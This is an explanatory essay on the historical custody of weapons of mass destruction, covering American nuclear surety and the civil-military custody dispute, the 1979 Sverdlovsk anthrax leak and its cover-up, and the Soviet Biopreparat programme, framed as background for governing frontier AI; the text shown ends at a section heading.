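# How safely states have kept weapons of mass destruction, and what their record implies for frontier AI

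## What custody of dangerous weapons requires and how it can fail

Governments have kept nuclear weapons since 1945, and chemical and biological weapons for longer. They have dropped bombs by mistake, let germs escape from laboratories, given clearances to spies and lied to people who lived downwind. They have also gone eighty years without a known accidental nuclear explosion of a weapon. This record bears on what we should expect if a government held the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

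Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier model consists of its weights, which are the numbers that training produces, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. Private companies develop most frontier models today. Some proposals would replace these companies with a centralized AI project, a single national effort that a government runs or directs. People often compare such a project to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

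### Custody and its failures

Custody means keeping a dangerous weapon, material or capability so that nobody releases, steals or misuses it or sets it off by accident. Official definitions are narrower. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines custody as responsibility for controlling who may move a nuclear weapon, hand it over or get access to it. In May 1948, a committee of American officers and officials drew up a longer list of the custodian's duties, which were to account for the weapons, protect them in storage, inspect and repair them, and make them available for training and scientific study. The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) reprinted the list in its *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

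Custody can depend on a few people and a piece of hardware. In the 1960s, National Guard units manned about half of the anti-aircraft missile sites in the continental United States, but the law barred them from holding the nuclear warheads. The Army therefore posted about six of its own soldiers at each Guard site to control the plug that armed the warhead.

Custody can fail in five ways:

- Accidental release or detonation: in 1957 a hydrogen bomb fell out of an American bomber near Albuquerque, New Mexico, and its conventional explosive went off.
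- Theft or leak by an insider, meaning a person with authorized access who steals, leaks or misuses what the institution guards: Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.
- Unauthorized or mistaken use: letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army laboratory had sent them.
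- Deliberate harm to the state's own population: between 1945 and 1947 doctors working with the American bomb programme injected plutonium into eighteen hospital patients without their informed consent.
- Concealment: when anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat.

One event can fit several of these categories. The scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters was both an insider and an unauthorized user. Another category is the near miss, in which a safeguard, a person or chance prevents a possible catastrophe. In 1961, for example, a bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and neither of its hydrogen bombs exploded.

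All custody of weapons involves ordinary secrecy, such as a government's refusal to say where it stores its warheads. This differs from a cover-up, in which officials who know what happened deliberately hide it or explain it falsely. The disclosure lag, the time between an event and its public acknowledgment by the body responsible, can be long in either case.

### The always/never requirement

A nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders it and never at any other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma". Political leaders want to rule out accidental and unauthorized use, but deterrence is thought to depend on retaliation being certain, even after a surprise attack (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2019).

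Readiness and safety conflict because the measures that make a weapon quick to use tend to make it easier to use wrongly. A bomb whose nuclear core is stored in another building cannot produce a nuclear explosion in a fire, and a thief who takes it has only part of a weapon. But the bomb cannot be used until some hours after an order arrives. A complete bomb on an aircraft at the end of a runway is ready in minutes, but it is close to jet fuel that could catch fire.

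American commanders faced this problem in the 1950s. From 1955, President Eisenhower let military units keep bombs of more than 600 kilotons, but he left legal custody with a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The core of such a bomb was a separate capsule, which a crew had to install before loading the bomb on an aircraft. In April 1956, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote that a crew that loaded its bomb before the president authorized the transfer had to unload it to put in the capsule. If a crew flew an incomplete bomb away from a threatened base, he added, it had to land before it could attack. A practice alert in June 1955 had already exposed serious delays in passing on the authorization.

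The remedy moved the balance toward "always". From May 1956, once any one of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency, all finished weapons in AEC hands would pass to the military automatically, without the president's specific approval. The transfer did not by itself permit anyone to fire the weapons, though Eisenhower also gave advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the air defense of the United States. In 1960 a new agreement ended the automatic transfer and required an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority.

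Time pressure explains much of this. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* reports that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, planned in the late 1940s on having 45 days to go to war, but had only 15 minutes by the start of the 1960s. The political scientist Scott Sagan, in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, wrote that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". In its own history, the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy) similarly called quick reaction "not by any means compatible" with protection against inadvertent detonation or launch.

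A chapter in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third requirement, civilian control, which is much stricter for nuclear weapons than for conventional ones. It describes the three requirements as a trilemma.

### Surety, containment and the treaty on biological weapons

Surety is the American term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under authorized control. For safety, the Department of Defense sets numerical limits. In normal conditions, before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a crash or a fire, the limit is one in a million per accident. If the weapon's conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the probability of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must also be no more than one in a million.

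Engineers meet these limits largely with two kinds of component. A stronglink is a switch that blocks electrical energy from the firing system until it receives a unique pattern of pulses, which lightning or a short circuit will not reproduce. One of the patterns is never stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. A weaklink is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under heat or shock. In a fire, the weaklink should fail before the stronglink does, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

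Procedures guard against failures that hardware cannot prevent. The two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice the other's mistakes. Screening programmes examine the health, conduct and reliability of everyone in these roles.

The limits are design requirements, not a measured safety record, since nobody can observe a billion weapon lifetimes. The requirement that a weapon always work when ordered also still conflicts with the requirement that it never detonate otherwise. The least sensitive explosives are heavier and bulkier than ordinary ones, so some American warheads don't use them, for the sake of performance.

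Laboratories that handle dangerous germs use a different system, a scale of four biosafety levels. Level 1 covers microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and staff work with them at an open bench. At level 3, for agents that can cause serious disease when inhaled, air flows inward and staff do the risky steps inside ventilated cabinets. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola virus, and staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or work through gloves built into an airtight cabinet. These measures protect mainly against accidents. Stopping an employee who means to carry a sample out depends on guards and vetting. Accounting helps less than it does with warheads, which an inspector can count, because microbes multiply and a thief could grow a new stock from a trace.

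International control is weaker for germs too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work with dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes, so the same fermenter may be legal or illegal depending on its owner's intent. The convention has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, by contrast, has an organization with its own inspectors.

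### Who held the American warheads

For twenty years American officials argued over whether civilians or soldiers should have custody of nuclear weapons. Congress first chose civilians, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilian commissioners, took over the Army's bombs at the end of that year and began work in January 1947. At a White House meeting that April, President Truman learned that the country had only about 13 weapons, none of them assembled.

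The military wanted the bombs back almost at once, and the Berlin crisis of 1948 made the dispute urgent. Defense Secretary James Forrestal argued that whoever had to use a bomb should keep it, because crews needed to know its defects and trust it. He also said that divided authority invited confusion in an attack, and that military custody would allow the bombs to be stored nearer to the aircraft.

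David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the atomic bomb was no ordinary weapon and had political consequences worldwide. His side also had a technical case. Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, believed that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the scientists who inspected them were also the people who improved them. Wainstein reports that Lilienthal suspected the larger purpose of the request was to make the president decide whether he would use the bomb, and against what targets.

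In mid-July 1948 Truman told Forrestal that he would not have "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" decide when to drop a bomb. A week later, on 21 July, he heard both sides of the dispute over whether the AEC or the armed services should have custody of the bombs. According to *Meeting with the President* (1948), an account from the AEC's side, the meeting lasted fifteen minutes and Truman looked "worn and grim". Two days later he ruled for the AEC, citing public policy, the link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the world situation. Forrestal's diary gives the coming election as another reason. Quarrels among the armed services may also have influenced the decision, as Truman's budget director called the idea of handing them the bombs "a terrible prospect".

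The ruling remained formally in force, but the military took over the work of custody. By 1950 one permanent storage site had eleven AEC employees and about 500 military personnel, who inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. In 1951 the AEC's chairman said its custody had become an empty concept. The design of the early bombs made it easy to transfer custody in stages, because presidents could hand over the casing and keep the core. Truman released non-nuclear components in 1950 and nine complete bombs in 1951. Starting in 1953, Eisenhower sent cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers.

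Wainstein's figures for the weapons in each agency's hands show the pace, with the military share worked out from them:

| Year | AEC | Department of Defense | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The largest bombs were the last weapons the AEC held at military bases and on ships, and its custody of them became rather nominal. Wilson complained that the presence of a civilian custodian aboard a ship, even one with a good cover story, would reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In late 1956 the AEC therefore began naming ships' captains and base commanders as its custodians. Eisenhower ended the arrangement in 1959, and by 1966 the AEC held only about 1,800 weapons, roughly 6% of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg,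 offered to give them up, which would eliminate 36 posts and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson approved the change in February 1967.

The Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), writing for the winning side, describes the dispute over the transfer as bitter but ending in harmony. Still, the sequence of events is fairly clear. Supporters argued for the transfer on grounds of speed, familiarity and unity of command, and each step followed from a demand for readiness or from the fact that soldiers were already doing the job. A law that assigns custody to civilians does not keep it with them if they lack the staff to do the work.

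### Four questions, and what nobody can count

Cases from different countries and decades are easier to compare if we ask the same four questions about each: what failed, who knew, how the truth came out and after how long, and what changed. *Broken Arrow Accidents* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes the bomb that fell near Albuquerque, a case that illustrates these questions. "Broken Arrow" is the US military's term for a serious accident with a nuclear weapon that does not create a risk of war.

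On 22 May 1957, a ten-megaton bomb weighing 42,000 pounds fell through the closed bomb bay doors of a B-36 bomber. In one version of events, turbulence threw a crewman off balance and he grabbed the release lever to steady himself. The plutonium was stored elsewhere in the aircraft, so the explosion was conventional. It left a crater 25 feet wide and killed a cow. The military's nuclear weapons organization knew about the accident because it cleaned up the site. The public found out more than two decades later, in the 1980s, when the Air Force released documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The museum's account does not cover what changed after the accident.

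Without that request for documents, the accident would be missing from the public record, and the same must be true of others. Only discovered failures can be counted. The museum lists 32 reported Broken Arrows since 1950. *Nuclear Accidents*, from the William J. Perry Project, gives 32 in one place and 33 in another. It also cites a 1970s study that found that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968.

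The estimated risk of a detonation depends heavily on how many weapons are counted as having been in accidents. If every weapon had met today's limit of one nuclear detonation per million accidents, the chance of at least one detonation would be roughly one in 31,000 for 32 weapons and one in 800 for 1,200. Neither figure measures the real danger of those years, since many incidents were minor and the older bombs did not have to meet the limit.

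Undercounting also distorts comparisons between countries. Much of what is known about American accidents comes from documents that the government released, either by choice or because the law required it. A state with no disclosure law and no free press may have a shorter list of known failures only because nobody has been able to look.

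## The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak of 1979

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Ural Mountains, and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. It controlled the laboratory, the hospitals, the newspapers and access to the city, so for years outsiders could not disprove the story, and some leading American scientists came to believe it. After the Soviet Union fell, one of those scientists led the study that traced the outbreak to the laboratory.

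Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. The bacterium that causes it, *Bacillus anthracis*, forms spores that can survive for decades. People usually catch anthrax through cuts in the skin when they handle infected animals or hides. More rarely, they catch it by eating infected meat or breathing in spores. The disease does not normally pass from one person to another, which limited the harm at Sverdlovsk.

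### The release

The laboratory stood in Compound 19, a military site in the south of the city. About 5,000 people lived in the compound's apartment blocks, and another 10,000 lived next door in Compound 32, an army base. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes the laboratory as an industrial plant for producing spores.

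The best-known account of the accident comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization, who repeated what he had heard. According to a Los Angeles Times report reprinted in Dawn, he said that workers on one shift removed a clogged air filter and left a note asking the next shift to fit a new one. The note went missing or nobody acted on it, and several hours passed before anyone noticed. A retired counterintelligence officer also described the accident to the journalist Alexander Pashkov for a 1992 documentary. Citing telephone intercepts at the laboratory, he said that a technician had forgotten to replace a safety filter, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald in 2021. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that staff failed to replace a filter.

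The spores escaped on Monday 2 April. The wind that day blew from the north-northwest, away from the city centre, and carried them over a neighbourhood of small private houses, Compound 32 and a ceramics factory with about 1,500 daytime workers. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) dates the first illness to 4 April. Patients had fever, cough and trouble breathing, and fatal cases lasted three days on average. Eighteen of the recorded patients worked at the ceramics factory, ten of them in one open hall where about 450 people made pipes.

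Animals died farther out, in six villages to the south-southeast. In Abramovo, a village of about 100 houses 50 kilometres from the laboratory, sheep began to die on 5 April. Within a week the villagers had lost seven sheep and a cow.

Laboratory tests confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Starting the next day, ambulances took most suspected cases to one hospital, and medical teams visited patients' homes, gave the antibiotic tetracycline to their households and disinfected their kitchens. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and the city asphalted several dirt streets. In mid-April, clinics began offering a vaccine to healthy adults aged 18 to 55 in the district where most patients lived. About 80% of the 59,000 eligible people received at least one dose.

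Sources differ on how many people died:

- 64: two Soviet doctors gave this figure in the United States in 1988, out of 96 cases. They said that all the dead had intestinal anthrax.
- 68: the Russian government used a list of this many names, compiled from KGB records, to compensate the families of the dead.
- 66: Meselson and colleagues started from the 68 names, removed three people whose preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added an unidentified man whom pathologists had examined.

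These totals are close, probably because they rest on much the same official records. Some other estimates are higher. *The sepsis model*, a medical review, cites an analysis that put the outbreak at about 250 cases and 100 deaths, and *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites witnesses who spoke of about 105 deaths. Early rumours of a thousand or more deaths remain unsupported. Meselson and colleagues compared the list of 68 with gravestones, hospital lists and autopsy notes, and concluded that it may include most or all of the dead.

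### What officials told doctors and the public

The military did not tell the civilian authorities what had happened. According to the account Dawn reprinted, hospital officials were told only to prepare for some kind of infectious disease, and local health officials had to work out the rest.

Officials said that people had fallen ill from eating the meat of sick animals. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at highway checkpoints seized and burned meat coming into the city from the south. Viktor Romanenko, then a researcher in the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times that he knew at once that the disease did not come from food, because the pattern and timing of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he said. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat.

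The KGB, the Soviet security service, covered up the leak by removing medical records from Romanenko's office and from hospitals. Before she could go home, Raisa Smirnova, a ceramics worker who survived a week unconscious, had to sign a promise not to speak about the events for 25 years. When a New York Times correspondent called the local evening paper, the editor told his staff to stop answering long-distance calls.

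The case records suggest that the silence may have led to avoidable deaths. The first recorded illness came two days after the release, so a warning on 3 April could have reached people before any of them had symptoms. By 11 April, when the laboratory confirmed anthrax, at least 21 people were dead. At least 27 others fell ill on or after 12 April and later died. Common antibiotics can cure anthrax if treatment begins early enough, so some of these people might have lived if doctors had known who had been downwind.

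Some of the medicine probably also went to the wrong people because of the false explanation. Giving tetracycline to a patient's household makes sense if the family has shared a bad meal. But many of the victims had breathed in the spores at work, so their colleagues were in more danger than their families. Nobody can say how many deaths a warning would have prevented, because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks and thousands of people would have had to keep taking the drugs for that long. The vaccination campaign may have saved some lives even though officials misstated the reason for it.

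### Why outside experts accepted the official story

News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from that spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. By early 1980 they believed that the laboratory had released anthrax, which suggested that Moscow was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. Moscow denied it, and in March 1980 its news agency published an article titled "A Germ of Lying".

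The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence, but it did not convince him. Most of it came secondhand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson did find one important clue. In an interview in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalled looking up the villages named in a Soviet veterinary journal and seeing that four of them lay in a straight line. He thought a highway might explain this.

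The American government had also damaged its own credibility when the Reagan administration accused Soviet allies in Southeast Asia of using a poison known as "yellow rain". Meselson helped to discredit that accusation. According to Wade's *Method & Madness* (1994), the samples were the pollen-filled droppings of jungle bees. Wampler and Blanton think this episode probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk, since the anthrax charge came from the same intelligence agencies.

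Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, so Meselson asked to meet the Soviet doctors elsewhere. *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson, 1986) records that the Soviet embassy telephoned on 23 August 1986 to invite him to Moscow. Six days later he was briefing American diplomats there. According to a cable, *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson* (U.S. Embassy Moscow, 1986), he described the bad-meat explanation as plausible. Joshua Lederberg, an American biologist and Nobel laureate, also went to Moscow that year and wrote that the Soviet account was "very likely to be true".

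Meselson was more cautious in Washington that September. He said the Soviet story seemed consistent but neither side had made a satisfactory case, and he wanted further talks to test the story. State Department officials complained that he had not asked the Soviets hard questions. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their case in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible". He told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported that explanation.

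The story was persuasive because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's animals since before 1917, sheep and cattle had died that spring, and the doctors who spoke to Meselson had treated the patients. The doctors said that most of the victims were men because the head of a household gets the largest portion of meat. In a secret report in May 1988, CIA analysts called the story a fabrication. They were right about the source of the outbreak, but Meselson had some reason to distrust the details of their case. They believed that soldiers had handled the emergency almost alone, whereas his later study found that the military had played little or no part in the medical response. They also thought that the later victims must have eaten infected meat, because they assumed that inhaled anthrax kills within days.

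### How the 1994 study showed an airborne release

Meselson kept asking to visit Sverdlovsk, and after the Soviet Union collapsed the Russian authorities agreed. He went with a team in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so the team had to assemble its own. They had the list of 68 names and inspected the victims' graves in a special part of a city cemetery. Meselson's wife, the sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead and with nine survivors or their families. The team also had notes from 42 autopsies. Lev Grinberg, one of the local pathologists, had secretly preserved evidence from the outbreak.

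The autopsies showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax in the tissue between the victims' lungs, and tainted meat could not easily explain that damage.

Meselson and colleagues mapped where 66 patients, some of whom had survived, had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April. They had both a home and a workplace address for each of these patients, and placed most of them at work. Fifty-seven fell in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Another three worked outside the strip but lived in it. Three of the remaining six had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

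Five men who lived and worked outside the affected part of the city helped to date the leak. All five had attended classes for army reservists at Compound 32. A diary showed that the classes began on the morning of 2 April and that the men went home each evening, so they could hardly have caught anthrax at the compound before that day. The spores must have escaped by 4 April, when the first recorded victim fell ill.

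The researchers then checked the weather records from the city's airport. Within that period, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, when it held that direction from 4 a.m. to 7 p.m. For the rest of the month it did so in fewer than 2% of the readings. The six villages where animals died lay on an extension of the same line to the south-southeast. For contaminated meat to explain the outbreak, it would have had to infect both people and sheep along a straight line through homes, factories, an army base and distant farms.

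One Russian official objected that if the spores came from Compound 19, most of the cases should have been close to it. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud thins as it drifts but also widens, so it reaches more people. In their model, the dose along the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and three kilometres from the source, while the total dose across its width falls by a factor of only four. But they could not explain why nobody under 24 had caught inhalation anthrax.

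The study also explained the late deaths without relying on infected meat. Symptoms most often began nine or ten days after the release, and the longest delay in a fatal case was 43 days. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that spores could remain in the lungs for weeks before causing disease.

### How much escaped, and what strain it was

The Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, which could account for a leak of a few milligrams, but a leak of several kilograms could only have come from a plant making a weapon.

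Meselson and colleagues used deaths at the ceramics factory to estimate how many spores had escaped. About 2% of the workers in the pipe hall, 2.8 kilometres from the laboratory, had died. The team assumed that a dose of 8,000 spores would kill half of the people who inhaled it, and that people differ in susceptibility as widely as monkeys did in a large experiment. On those assumptions, a dose of nine spores would kill 2% of people. In the team's model of the plume, each worker would have inhaled that dose if about four billion spores had escaped. A second estimate, which assumed a higher lethal dose and equal susceptibility, was 150 times larger. By weight, the two estimates range from a few milligrams to nearly a gram.

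The American estimates were far higher. The Defense Intelligence Agency claimed in 1986 that as much as 10 kilograms (22 pounds) of dry spores had escaped. William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons for the US Army for more than thirty years, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's figures. Alibek insisted that Compound 19 had been making anthrax on an industrial scale.

The lower range fits the deaths better. If the plume model is roughly right, a release of 10 kilograms would have given each pipe worker more than ten million spores, yet nearly all of them survived. But the model assumes fine particles that stay airborne, so it would miss any coarser powder that fell near the laboratory. A small leak would not prove that the work was innocent, because the amount that escapes through a vent in a few hours is weak evidence of how much the plant was making. Wade also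 asked why Moscow would go to such lengths to lie about a research accident.

Sahl and colleagues later sequenced bacterial DNA from the preserved tissue of two victims. Only about 1.2% of the genetic material came from the bacterium, but that was enough to recover nearly all of its genome. They compared this genome with those of 193 other strains and found that it closely resembled natural ones. They saw no sign of genetic engineering or antibiotic resistance.

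This finding does not settle whether the laboratory was making weapons, because natural anthrax is deadly enough to use as a weapon. Sahl and colleagues argue that a weapons programme would have good reason not to alter a strain, since anthrax tends to become less virulent when laboratories grow it repeatedly. An earlier analysis, *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue*, had found that the bacteria were consistent with claims that the Soviet weapon strain, Anthrax 836, came from a rodent in the city of Kirov in the 1950s.

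### Yeltsin's admission and later denials

Russian journalists began to question the tainted-meat explanation in 1990, as censorship weakened. Officials at the laboratory told them that they had been working on a better vaccine in 1979 and knew of no leak.

The admission came from Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, who had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he told President George H. W. Bush privately that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. On 27 May, thirteen years after the outbreak, a Russian newspaper printed an interview in which he said that the KGB had admitted "that our military development was the cause".

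Yeltsin's part is unclear. He said in an interview that he believed the KGB and the military had lied to him about the outbreak. But he also said that he had gone to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, when he learned of the weapons work, and that Andropov had ordered the production facilities scrapped. In fact, the Soviet Union moved the facilities elsewhere and built a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. Yeltsin told the interviewer that he had kept quiet for so long because nobody had asked him.

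In April 1992 Yeltsin signed a law promising better pensions to the families of the dead. Nearly ten years later, Wampler and Blanton wrote that the money had apparently never arrived.

Other officials did not follow Yeltsin's lead. In September 1992 the head of the committee he had created to oversee biological and chemical disarmament expressed doubt that the infection had come from the laboratory. After the 1994 study, The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* quoted an American diplomat who still considered the treaty violation an open issue.

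In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, deputy head of the defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, denied the leak in a newspaper interview. He said that in 1979 the laboratory had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines. He also said that he had used a computer to compare three explanations, and that sabotage by someone who wanted to discredit the institute had scored highest.

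Most of his other arguments conflict with the evidence. He claimed that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the government's own list of the dead includes five residents of Compound 19. He said that a single release would have killed everyone within two or three days, but Meselson and colleagues documented long delays. He also wrongly claimed that people had fallen ill 50 kilometres away; the villagers of Abramovo reported dead sheep but no human cases.

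His claim that scientists had found four different strains in the victims was better supported. Sahl and colleagues saw no mixture of strains in the two victims they studied, but they could not rule one out, and earlier work had found signs of a mixture in other samples. Finding several strains would not prove that the laboratory wasn't the source, because it could have been growing more than one.

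Russia no longer holds Yeltsin's position. According to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*, some Russian officials still hold to the tainted-meat story. By 2021, according to the New York Times report, the government was silent about what had happened, and the theory that Western agents had released the spores was gaining ground in Russia.

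## Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons program

The laboratory at Sverdlovsk was one site in the largest known biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and signed it in April 1972, while secretly expanding its weapons work. It placed much of that work in Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when the director of a Biopreparat institute defected to Britain.

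### Why the programme grew after the ban

The Soviet programme began in 1928 and was producing little by the late 1960s. Some commanders wanted to close it because the country's nuclear forces were growing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) credits its revival to General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee. Ovchinnikov wanted the Soviet Union to catch up with the West in genetic engineering, and the military was the most likely source of money. He supposedly remarked that party leaders would never pay for medicine: "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the party's approval of a massive expansion to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed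 the Biological Weapons Convention.

Soviet officials also doubted that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American program in 1969, and reporters watched the disposal of the weapons. But when a Soviet delegation toured former weapons laboratories in August 1972, its leader complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the Soviet program that the United States was still developing germ weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

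From late 1969 until mid-1971 the FBI and the Army used a double agent to send Moscow false reports of a secret American biological weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, called this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. They thought it might have strengthened Soviet suspicions that the United States had such a programme. Judging from his interviews with former officials and scientists, Leitenberg later wrote that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

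### Cover, secrecy and size

Leitenberg divides the programme into four parts: Biopreparat and the facilities of the ministries of Defence, Agriculture and Health. The military directed all four through a new branch of its General Staff. Scientists worked on weapons against people under the codename Ferment, and on weapons against animals and crops under the codename Ekology.

The program's civilian cover was hard to see through because some of the civilian work was real. A 1974 decree promoted biotechnology in Soviet medicine, farming and industry. Outlook India's *Irkutsk To Sverdlovsk* describes how American intelligence found sites with both military links and real medical or agricultural functions. Analysts could not easily tell which parts of a site were working on weapons.

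Officials compartmentalised knowledge within the programme. Because the work was illegal, they classified it more highly than nuclear weapons and required a special "F" clearance. Even Biopreparat managers were not cleared to know what the leadership had decided about using the weapons, so most people who later described the programme could only guess at its purpose.

Estimates of its size measure different things. In his memoir, *Biohazard*, Alibek wrote of more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities across the programme's four parts, plus a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* puts the whole programme's staff at about 60,000 at its peak in the late 1980s. *Секретное биологическое оружие СССР*, an article on the Russian news portal Rambler,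 cites Alibek for a staff of 30,000 to 60,000 at Biopreparat alone. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that only 1,000 to 2,000 people at Biopreparat were experts on deadly pathogens.

According to Leitenberg, the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them by 1990, though he gave the number as 12 in an interview for Dossier Center's Russian investigation *Ужасы нашего городка*. Scientists had tried to make germs that would resist antibiotics and be harder for doctors to identify, but the stockpiles still held strains that had not been genetically modified. The delivery systems were for aircraft that could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. Leitenberg concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China.

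### Stepnogorsk

The plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan, took over anthrax production from Sverdlovsk after the 1979 leak. It could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, according to Wampler and Blanton. Its strain, which Alibek had developed, was three times as lethal as the one at Sverdlovsk.

The 300 tons is the amount the plant could have made in a war, and it may never have held that much. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight such reserve plants in the programme. Together they could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order to prepare for a major war with the United States.

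The move took production away from a large city but kept the illegal work going. American officials did not see inside Stepnogorsk until 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent.

### Accidents inside the programme

Soviet officials had already moved a laboratory after an earlier accident. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of an army institute near Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. The government then moved the institute to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away.

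Island sites carried risks too. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, a port on the Aral Sea. The first patient was a young scientist from a research ship that had sailed near Vozrozhdeniye Island, where the military tested biological weapons in the open air. Most accounts give ten cases and three deaths, but Zilinskas, who dates the outbreak to 1972, gives twelve cases and five deaths.

Zilinskas writes that the virus escaped during a weapons test and the wind carried it to the ship. Pyotr Burgasov, a retired general who had helped lead Soviet defences against biological attack, gave a similar account to a Russian newspaper in 2001. Soviet health officials who investigated at the time thought the scientist had caught smallpox ashore at one of the ship's stops. That was possible, because the disease was still circulating in nearby Afghanistan, but she later said she had never left the ship.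 A weapons test seems the likelier cause, though nobody outside the Russian military can check the island's records. The Soviet government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization, and the details reached the West only about thirty years later.

Another accident, in April 1988, killed Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at a Biopreparat virus institute in Siberia. He pricked himself with a syringe while injecting guinea pigs with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, and died within weeks. According to Alibek, Ustinov's colleagues kept virus from his body, found it more potent than the strain they had been using, and named it "Variant U" after him.

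### Pasechnik's defection and the Politburo papers

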